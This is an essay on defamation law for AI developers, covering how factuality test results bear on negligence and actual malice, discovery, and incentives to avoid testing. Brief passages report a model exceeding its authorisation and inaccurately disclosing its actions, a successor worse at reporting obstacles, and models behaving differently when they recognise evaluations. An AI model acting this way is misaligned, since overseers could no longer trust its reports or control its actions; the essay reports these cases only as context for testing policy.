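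Results also become outdated when the developer replaces the model. Guessing increased between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, which is a reason not to assume that errors decline with each version, so neither side can simply apply last year's figure to this year's model. A model may also behave differently under test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured rate of false claims will be too low. Nobody has shown that this affects factual questions specifically.

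Outsiders often find it hard to judge how reliable a test is. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the GPT-6 Astra card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of items. The number of items affects how precisely a test can estimate the true rate. If a model invents crimes for six of ten people, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If it does so for 600 of 1,000, the range is about 57% to 63%. Someone who saw only the first result would have grounds for concern, but could honestly doubt that most such accusations were false.

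These weaknesses matter differently under negligence and actual malice. Under negligence, a court considers what a reasonable developer would have concluded from the result, and an alarming figure from a poor test may be a reason to run a better one. Actual malice depends on what the people responsible believed. If they thought a 60% error rate came from unusually hard questions and that live search would solve the problem, they lacked serious doubts, even if they were wrong and a more careful team would have checked. That defence is less believable if they had also seen results for the finished product.

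### Whose knowledge counts

If an evaluation team reports the 60% rate but the executives who approve the release never read the report, their ignorance gives the company little protection against a negligence claim. The law generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, if the information is relevant to their duties. A court could also find constructive knowledge, since a careful company would make sure that such a result reached those executives.

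To prove actual malice, the plaintiff might invoke the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a court adds together what different employees know and attributes the total to the company. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks must report to the government any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than that amount by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it.

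On appeal, the bank objected to the judge's instruction that it knew everything its employees collectively knew. Under that instruction, if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up information as they divide up work and should not escape liability just because no single employee had all of it.

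The reasoning seems to fit AI developers well. The evaluation team may know the error rate, the product team may know how often people ask about criminal records, and the support staff may have read the complaints. Their combined knowledge could amount to serious doubts about a group of answers, even if no one person had those doubts.

The bring-home requirement is an obstacle to treating evaluation results as a developer's knowledge. *Dongguk University v. Yale University* (2013), one of the decisions Adams relied on for the requirement in the Google case, shows how strict it can be. A Yale administrator had mistakenly confirmed that a professor at Dongguk, a Korean university, held a Yale doctorate. When the doctorate turned out to be fake, Yale wrongly told reporters that its confirmation was a forgery. The information that would have corrected the statement was inside Yale, but the appeals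 court found no actual malice because the people responsible for the statement had not knowingly or recklessly lied.

*Bank of New England* is also narrower than it first appears. The reporting duty belonged to the bank, and the employees' knowledge consisted of facts about customers' transactions and the rules that applied to them. The prosecution had to prove separately that the bank acted wilfully, and the appeals court based that finding on evidence of the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations, not on the combined knowledge of innocent employees. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court rejected the use of collective knowledge to prove fault under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. That case is closer to defamation, because the Act also covers reckless disregard of the truth.

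The better view is that a result known only to the evaluation team can prove negligence but not actual malice. *Sullivan* protects people who publish in good faith, and combining what several such people knew does not show that any of them doubted the statement. The drawback is that this view favors large developers over small ones, where the same person may run the tests and approve the release.

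How much this helps a developer depends on what it lets its evaluators do. OpenAI has introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it internally. If a factuality test could block a public release in the same way, the people who ran it would share responsibility for releasing the model, and their knowledge might satisfy the requirement. Adams was also willing to consider that Google's legal department might be among those responsible for policing its models' output, which favours a broad reading, since evaluators fit that description at least as well as lawyers do.

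Advertising can show that evaluation results reached people outside the evaluation team. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* promotes the "state-of-the-art performance" of GPT-6 Astra in several areas, including factuality. Somebody involved in the launch must therefore have known something about the factuality results. But they may have seen only a favourable summary, which would support the defence that they believed the model was reliable. A plaintiff therefore needs the detailed result and proof that a responsible person read it.

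### Obtaining the records

Plaintiffs can demand such evidence in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The main authority for defamation cases is *Herbert v. Lando* (1979). Anthony Herbert, a retired army officer who had accused his superiors of covering up war crimes in Vietnam, sued over a CBS broadcast that questioned his story. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, so his lawyers asked the producer, Barry Lando, what he had believed about his sources and how he had decided what to include. Lando refused to answer some questions, arguing that the First Amendment protected the editorial process.

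The Supreme Court ruled for Herbert. It would make little sense to require a plaintiff to prove the publisher's state of mind and then prohibit questions about it. The justices recognised that such questioning could be burdensome, since Lando's testimony already filled nearly 3,000 pages, but they relied on trial judges to keep requests relevant and reasonable. If editors have no constitutional privilege to keep their deliberations secret, a developer is unlikely to have one for its test results or discussions about releasing a model.

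A plaintiff should request the test questions as well as the rates, because an overall rate may hide the rate for questions about people. The model version, system prompt and search settings would help an expert compare the test with the product. To satisfy the bring-home requirement, the plaintiff also needs emails, meeting notes and access logs that show who received each result and when, and testimony from the people who approved the release. Starbuck can now seek such material from Google. Walters had a similar opportunity but offered no internal test results to the court.

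A developer can resist some requests. Judges may limit searches that cost too much for what they are likely to reveal, and they can order a plaintiff to keep trade secrets confidential. Communications with lawyers for legal advice are privileged. But the privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so sending an engineer's routine test result to the legal department would not make it privileged. A test that lawyers commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit would have more protection. Developers may respond to these rules by keeping fewer records or running fewer tests.

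A plaintiff can cite published evaluation results before discovery begins. Under the stricter federal pleading standard, a general allegation that chatbots make mistakes adds little. Citing a system card that reports a high error rate for the kind of question that led to the falsehood would make the claim more specific. The developer can hardly deny knowing what it published, and a court can ordinarily admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. The individuals responsible may still say they never read that part of the card, but this would be hard to believe of someone who approved its publication.

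Results from outside researchers are weaker evidence of actual malice, because a plaintiff would have to prove that the people responsible had read them and found them credible. Those people could honestly doubt the results, particularly if the researchers tested the model without search or used an unusual definition of hallucination. In negligence cases, courts generally expect a manufacturer to keep up with research on the dangers of its products, so ignoring a prominent benchmark may itself be careless.

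Outside tests often appear only after a model's release, too late to show what anyone knew when they approved it. They can still affect liability for later answers. If the developer's managers discuss a new benchmark showing that the model usually invents crimes when asked about little-known people, but leave the product unchanged, they can no longer rely on what they believed at launch to defend its later answers.

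## Whether tying liability to knowledge discourages testing

Developers choose which tests to run, and their lawyers can predict how a plaintiff would use the results. If what a developer learns from a test can make it liable, the developer may be better off not testing. The justices in *St. Amant* accepted a similar drawback when they adopted a rule that favours publishers who don't check their stories. But failing to test a model may do more harm than failing to check a single news story, because it may leave a flaw in a model that millions of people use.

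### What a firm gains by not knowing

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses how liability rules affect a firm's decision to find out how dangerous its activity is. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the result. Under strict liability, firms gather as much information as is best for society, because they pay for the harm whether or not they knew of it. Under negligence, whether they do so depends on the details of the rule, including whether a court considers the firm's decision to become informed as well as the care it took.

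An invented example shows why those details matter. Before releasing a model, a developer can run a $1 million test. The test has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix and cause $20 million of harm if left unfixed. Suppose first that the developer is liable only for what it actually knows.

Not testing: $0

Testing: $1 million + 30% × $5 million = $2.5 million

A developer that found the flaw would fix it, since the repair costs less than the harm. But the developer is better off not testing, which leaves the public with an expected loss of $6 million. Now suppose the developer is also liable for what a reasonable test would have shown.

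Not testing: 30% × $20 million = $6 million

Testing: $2.5 million

A constructive knowledge rule treats a developer as knowing what reasonable testing would have shown, which gives it a reason to test. Constructive knowledge counts toward negligence but not actual malice, so the incentive to stay ignorant comes mainly from suits by public figures and from claims for punitive or presumed damages.

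Most developers can be sued by both private people and public figures, and the same test measures the risk from both. If private people could recover for what a test would have shown and public figures could not, testing would still be worth its cost to the developer in this example as long as private people suffered more than about 42% of the harm. They may well suffer more than that if models fabricate most about little-known people. But many of those people never discover the falsehood, so the developer may not expect to pay for the harm.

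Insurance can affect whether a firm chooses to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that an uninformed firm can insure against the average risk, while a firm that investigates may learn that its own risk is high. A cautious firm may therefore prefer to pay the steady premium and not investigate. Insurance makes little difference when the repair is cheap. In the example, a fair premium for an untested model would be $6 million, and a developer that tests pays no more than that even if it finds the flaw. Insurance matters more when the repair is expensive. However, The Volokh Conspiracy warns that AI companies may find it impossible to buy liability cover.

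### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that chemical manufacturers had responded to this incentive. No toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and Wagner held the courts partly responsible. A plaintiff who develops cancer decades after exposure has to produce research showing that the product can cause it. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but if it does none, the plaintiff usually has no case, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

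A manufacturer that does the research risks what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge", because an unfavourable result may be the evidence a plaintiff needs. Some states offer a complete defence to companies whose research was state of the art. But the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue, and a jury may decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short of that standard, in which case the manufacturer loses the defence and the plaintiff can still use the research.

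The 80% figure doesn't show how much of the problem liability caused. Testing is expensive, and Wagner also blames market and regulatory failures. Wagner limits the argument to harms that appear long after exposure, because the cause of an immediate injury is easier to prove.

Fabrication is easier to study than cancer. A saved answer shows what the model wrote, and anyone with access to a released model can ask it questions, as Artificial Analysis does. Wagner cites an estimate that it would take three million exposed animals, and three million more for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million. To be equally confident that its model defames someone in fewer than one answer in a million, a developer would also need about three million answers, none of them defamatory. The model could write those quickly, whereas a rodent study takes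 two years, but checking the answers would still be a great deal of work.

Ignorance protects an AI developer less than it protects a chemical manufacturer, because outsiders can do some of the testing. But outsiders usually can't test a model before release or see how often people ask it about criminal records. By the time a case reaches trial, the model may have been retired, and the developer's records may be the only good evidence of how it behaved.

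### When testing makes a firm easier to sue

The first example was too generous in assuming that the repair removes all the harm and that plaintiffs can always prove what a test would have shown. Suppose instead that the $5 million repair still leaves $10 million of harm, and that having test records raises a developer's chance of being held liable from 20% to 60%.

Not testing: 30% × 20% × $20 million = $1.2 million

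Testing: $1 million + 30% × ($5 million + 60% × $10 million) = $4.3 million

The developer again prefers not to test. Yet the total cost, counting harm to victims as well as the developer's spending, is lower with testing:

Without testing: 30% × $20 million = $6 million

With testing: $1 million + 30% × ($5 million + $10 million) = $5.5 million

This problem is more serious than the first example because it arises even if the law holds developers responsible for what they should have known. A constructive knowledge standard encourages testing only if a plaintiff can prove what the missing test would have shown. Test records can also increase damages if they help a private plaintiff prove actual malice.

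The incentive also varies from one test to another. An overall accuracy score can help sell a model and is weak evidence that anyone doubted a particular answer. A test of how often the model invents crimes for little-known people would do almost nothing to advertise it, but a high rate would be some of the best evidence of serious doubts. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore publish many general benchmarks and leave out the test that would do most to protect private people. Cancelling that test to avoid the result might be wilful blindness, but if nobody ever proposes it, a plaintiff may have no decision to point to.

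### Environmental audits

American companies made much the same argument about environmental audits, in which a company checks its own compliance with pollution law. They complained that regulators and plaintiffs used the findings against them. Oregon responded in 1993 with a law giving audit reports a qualified privilege, which can keep them out of court. *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies* counts 27 states that have passed such laws. Some states also grant immunity, which spares a company certain penalties if it reports and corrects a violation.

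The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected a privilege and offered lower penalties instead. Under its 1995 policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way can have that part cut by 75%. In either case, the agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the law.

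The state laws seem to have achieved little. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed industrial facilities about their auditing, and *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports that the laws had no impact on how much companies audited or disclosed. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed audit privileges, but the agency did not conduct the survey. The weakness of the protection may partly explain the result. According to FindLaw, state laws do not restrict enforcement by federal agencies, so a company with a state privilege still had reason to worry about its audit reports.

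Economists who compared toxic pollution across states and industries found mixed effects. Some protections encouraged auditing and reduced pollution, even though government inspectors visited less often. Others weakened companies' reasons to avoid pollution so much that pollution increased. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied disclosures under the EPA policy and found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Immunity from prosecution also made disclosure more likely. These findings suggest that companies look for problems when they expect somebody else to find them. In the second example, that would mean a higher chance of liability without testing.

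The state survey could understate how much tying liability to knowledge discourages AI developers from testing. A factory that exceeds its pollution limit has generally broken the law whether or not it knows, so an audit reveals an existing violation. In a public figure's defamation suit, however, the developer's knowledge or doubt is part of what makes it liable. A developer that expects such suits therefore has a stronger reason not to test than a factory has not to audit. Developers and factories are more alike when the plaintiff is private, since failing to discover a flaw does not excuse a negligent developer.

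### Hospitals and self-critical analysis

Hospitals use committees of doctors to review their colleagues' mistakes. Nearly every state keeps some of these committees' records out of malpractice suits, on the theory that doctors will not criticise each other candidly if a plaintiff might read their comments. A 1986 federal law added protection for the reviewers and required hospitals to report serious disciplinary actions to a national database. In 1995 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that about 75% of hospitals had reported nothing in more than three years.

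This is weak evidence about how much review hospitals did, because they could correct doctors informally and did not have to report suspensions of 30 days or less. But if protecting records were enough to produce strict review, more than a quarter of hospitals would probably have found something to report.

The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that after the change, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan for other reasons. Still, the health system did not have the increase in lawsuits we would expect if the argument against testing were right.

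A developer could not easily copy this approach. The hospital knows which patient it injured and can approach that person before a lawyer does. A developer that finds a 60% error rate doesn't know whom its model has defamed, so it can't apologise to them or offer a settlement.

Companies outside medicine have asked courts to recognise a privilege of self-critical analysis, which would protect candid internal reviews from disclosure. A few courts have done so, but FindLaw notes that they have rarely applied it to compliance audits. *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply with Federal Environmental Mandates* (Knight, 2012) therefore argues for a federal statute to protect environmental audits. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) calls the dispute over audit protection a stalemate and proposes a court-made privilege, which experimental research would help define.

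*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) is probably the most relevant decision for AI evaluations. An injured crew member wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee from before the accident. The appeals court held that no self-critical analysis privilege protected such routine reviews. It said companies have good reasons to carry them out anyway, including avoiding the lawsuits that follow accidents. Tests that a developer runs before release seem similar.

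The case for secrecy is also weaker for a test score than for a conversation among doctors. A surgeon may soften a criticism that a plaintiff might read, but a count of false answers is the same whoever sees it. Engineers' comments about the score are more like the doctors' conversation, because an engineer might leave a worrying interpretation out of an email, which could make it harder for managers to understand the risk.

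### Why developers test anyway

The court's reasoning in *Dowling* fits AI developers well in some respects. A developer has to measure accuracy to tell whether a change in training has made a model more accurate. Business customers want to know how reliable a product is, and competitors publish their own scores. If outsiders are going to test the model after release, the developer also has reason to find an embarrassing flaw first.

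Testing can also help in court, since Cason gave OpenAI credit in *Walters* for its work to reduce errors. A developer seeking such credit will be more convincing if it can show how much its error rate fell. In the second example, suppose that proof of testing and repair lowered the chance of liability to 10% instead of raising it to 60%. Testing would then cost the developer $2.8 million, still more than the $1.2 million cost of not testing, so credit for good conduct is not always enough to encourage testing. The developer would test if courts also treated the lack of testing as careless, and this raised the chance of liability without testing above about 47%.

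In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the model was meant to do more complex work without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less prone to "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorisation and how it described its work to users. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that tests had found more deception than in the previous model, including cases where the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had also delayed parts of the earlier GPT-6 Astra's development while it tested additional safeguards.

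The decision is good evidence that a large developer will sometimes look for serious flaws and act on them at a cost to itself. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same for false claims about strangers. A customer whose AI agent exceeds its instructions or misreports its work may notice and switch to a competitor. The person a chatbot defames is usually not a customer, and the user who asked the question may never learn that the answer was false. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to test GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct that would apply much less, or not at all, to testing its claims about private people's criminal records.

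OpenAI does not withhold every model that does worse on a test of honesty. It scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, even though GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles to its work. OpenAI may have had good reason to treat the two models differently, since GPT-6.1 Astra also had trouble staying within its authorisation. But a developer that sets its own standard can also decide which failures matter. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

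### Rules that would reward testing

The second example can be used to compare several remedies. The probabilities in the table are invented, and all costs are the developer's own, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 | 4.3 | No |
| Developers must report results, and the chance of liability after a test rises to 90% | 1.2 | 5.2 | No |
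| Courts protect test records, so the chance is 20% with or without a test | 1.2 | 2.2 | No |
| Safe harbour: no liability after testing and fixing | 1.2 | 2.5 | No |
| Duty to test: an 80% chance of liability without a test | 4.8 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Safe harbour, with a 50% chance of liability without a test | 3.0 | 2.5 | Yes |

Mandatory reporting strengthens the incentive not to test if developers have to report only what they happen to find. Similarly, in Polinsky and Shavell's (2012) model of product risks, firms that face negligence liability or no liability gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. Once a firm has the information, mandatory disclosure is better because it helps customers. A law could avoid much of this conflict between testing and disclosure by requiring every developer to run the same test and report the results,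 so that none could escape the duty by staying ignorant.

Protecting test records can discourage developers from fixing the flaws they find. In the example, a developer that finds the flaw would expect to pay $4 million in damages if it did nothing. Fixing the flaw would cost $5 million and still leave $2 million in expected damages, so the developer would not fix it. Society would then pay for a test that prevented nothing, and the total cost would rise to $7 million. The privilege would also deprive plaintiffs of records they can now request under *Herbert v. Lando*. Protecting engineers' tentative comments but not the scores would do less harm, although the two would be hard to separate.

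A safe harbour requires the developer to fix the problems it finds. In 2018 Ohio adopted a comparable rule for data breaches, giving companies a defence to some lawsuits if their security programmes follow a recognised framework. An AI version could protect a developer that had tested its model on questions about private people and added reasonable safeguards. The conditions would have to be clear in advance, or the safe harbour would be as unreliable as the state-of-the-art defence that Wagner criticises. But if developers know the test in advance, they can train a model to pass it without making the model much more accurate on other questions. A safe harbour would also leave the people harmed by the remaining errors without compensation.

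The table suggests that the chance of liability without a test matters most. Even with a complete safe harbour, the developer tests only if that chance exceeds about 42%, and without one the threshold is about 72%. A legislature could also get the developer to test by fining it for not testing, as long as the fine was large enough and regulators enforced it.

Negligence law can already treat a failure to test as a failure to take a precaution. The test in the second example costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of leading to a repair that costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of harm. Its expected benefit is $1.5 million, so a developer that omits it is negligent under Hand's formula. The plaintiff still has to prove what the test would have found, but a court could help by presuming that it would have found the flaw unless the developer showed otherwise. Wagner (2022) goes further, arguing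 in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules must make companies rigorously investigate widespread harms that they have deliberately avoided learning about. The proposal builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which uses tort law to make companies produce missing information about the risks they create.

Courts would have to apply such a duty with restraint, because a plaintiff's lawyer can always think of another test after the event. The case for requiring a test is strongest when users have already reported the failure or researchers have found it in similar models. A duty to test would not help public figures who sue, because a developer's failure to run a test does not show that anyone had the serious doubts that *St. Amant* requires.

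### Repairs made after the harm

A developer may worry that fixing a flaw will look like an admission that the earlier model was defective. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses part of this worry. If, after an injury, a defendant takes a measure that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct or a defect in the product. If Walters's case had reached a federal jury, he could not have argued that a filter added after the false answer proved OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT without one. Most states have a similar rule.

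The rule has exceptions that matter for language models. If the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff can use the repair to show that it was. For example, if a developer tells the jury that no filter could have blocked a false claim, the plaintiff may be able to show that the developer installed one a month later.

The rule also covers only measures taken after the harm in dispute. If Google had added a filter after Keene's first complaint, the rule would not prevent Keene from mentioning it in a claim over the June 2026 statement. The filter could show that Google knew of the problem by then, though it would also be evidence that Google had tried to solve it.

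Rule 407 does even less to encourage testing. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule covers a repair but not the investigation that led to it. Suppose a developer receives a complaint, runs a test that finds a 60% error rate, and adds a filter. The plaintiff may be unable to use the filter to prove negligence but can still ask for the test result. The rule therefore encourages developers to fix flaws they already know about but leaves them with much the same reasons not to look for new ones.

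### What AI testing laws cover

Governments have begun to require some developers to assess their models, but mainly for catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for assessing such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on catastrophic harm, so neither law is aimed at a model that falsely accuses people of crimes, even if it accuses thousands.

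The European Union's AI Act is worded more broadly. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and its introductory text mentions the spread of false content. However, the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation means using a model to influence people's beliefs or behaviour, which is different from a model inventing a criminal conviction in answer to an ordinary question. The Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems come closer to covering such errors. They would apply to a program that screens job applicants, but not to a general chatbot that an employer uses to look up an applicant's name.

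A legislature could fill the gap with a fairly modest requirement that developers ask their models about the criminal records of a random sample of people, most of whom have none, and report how often the models invent one. The sample would have to stay confidential to protect the people in it and to stop developers from training on the answers. Without such a requirement, developers' main legal reason to run this test is that a court might find them negligent if they don't.
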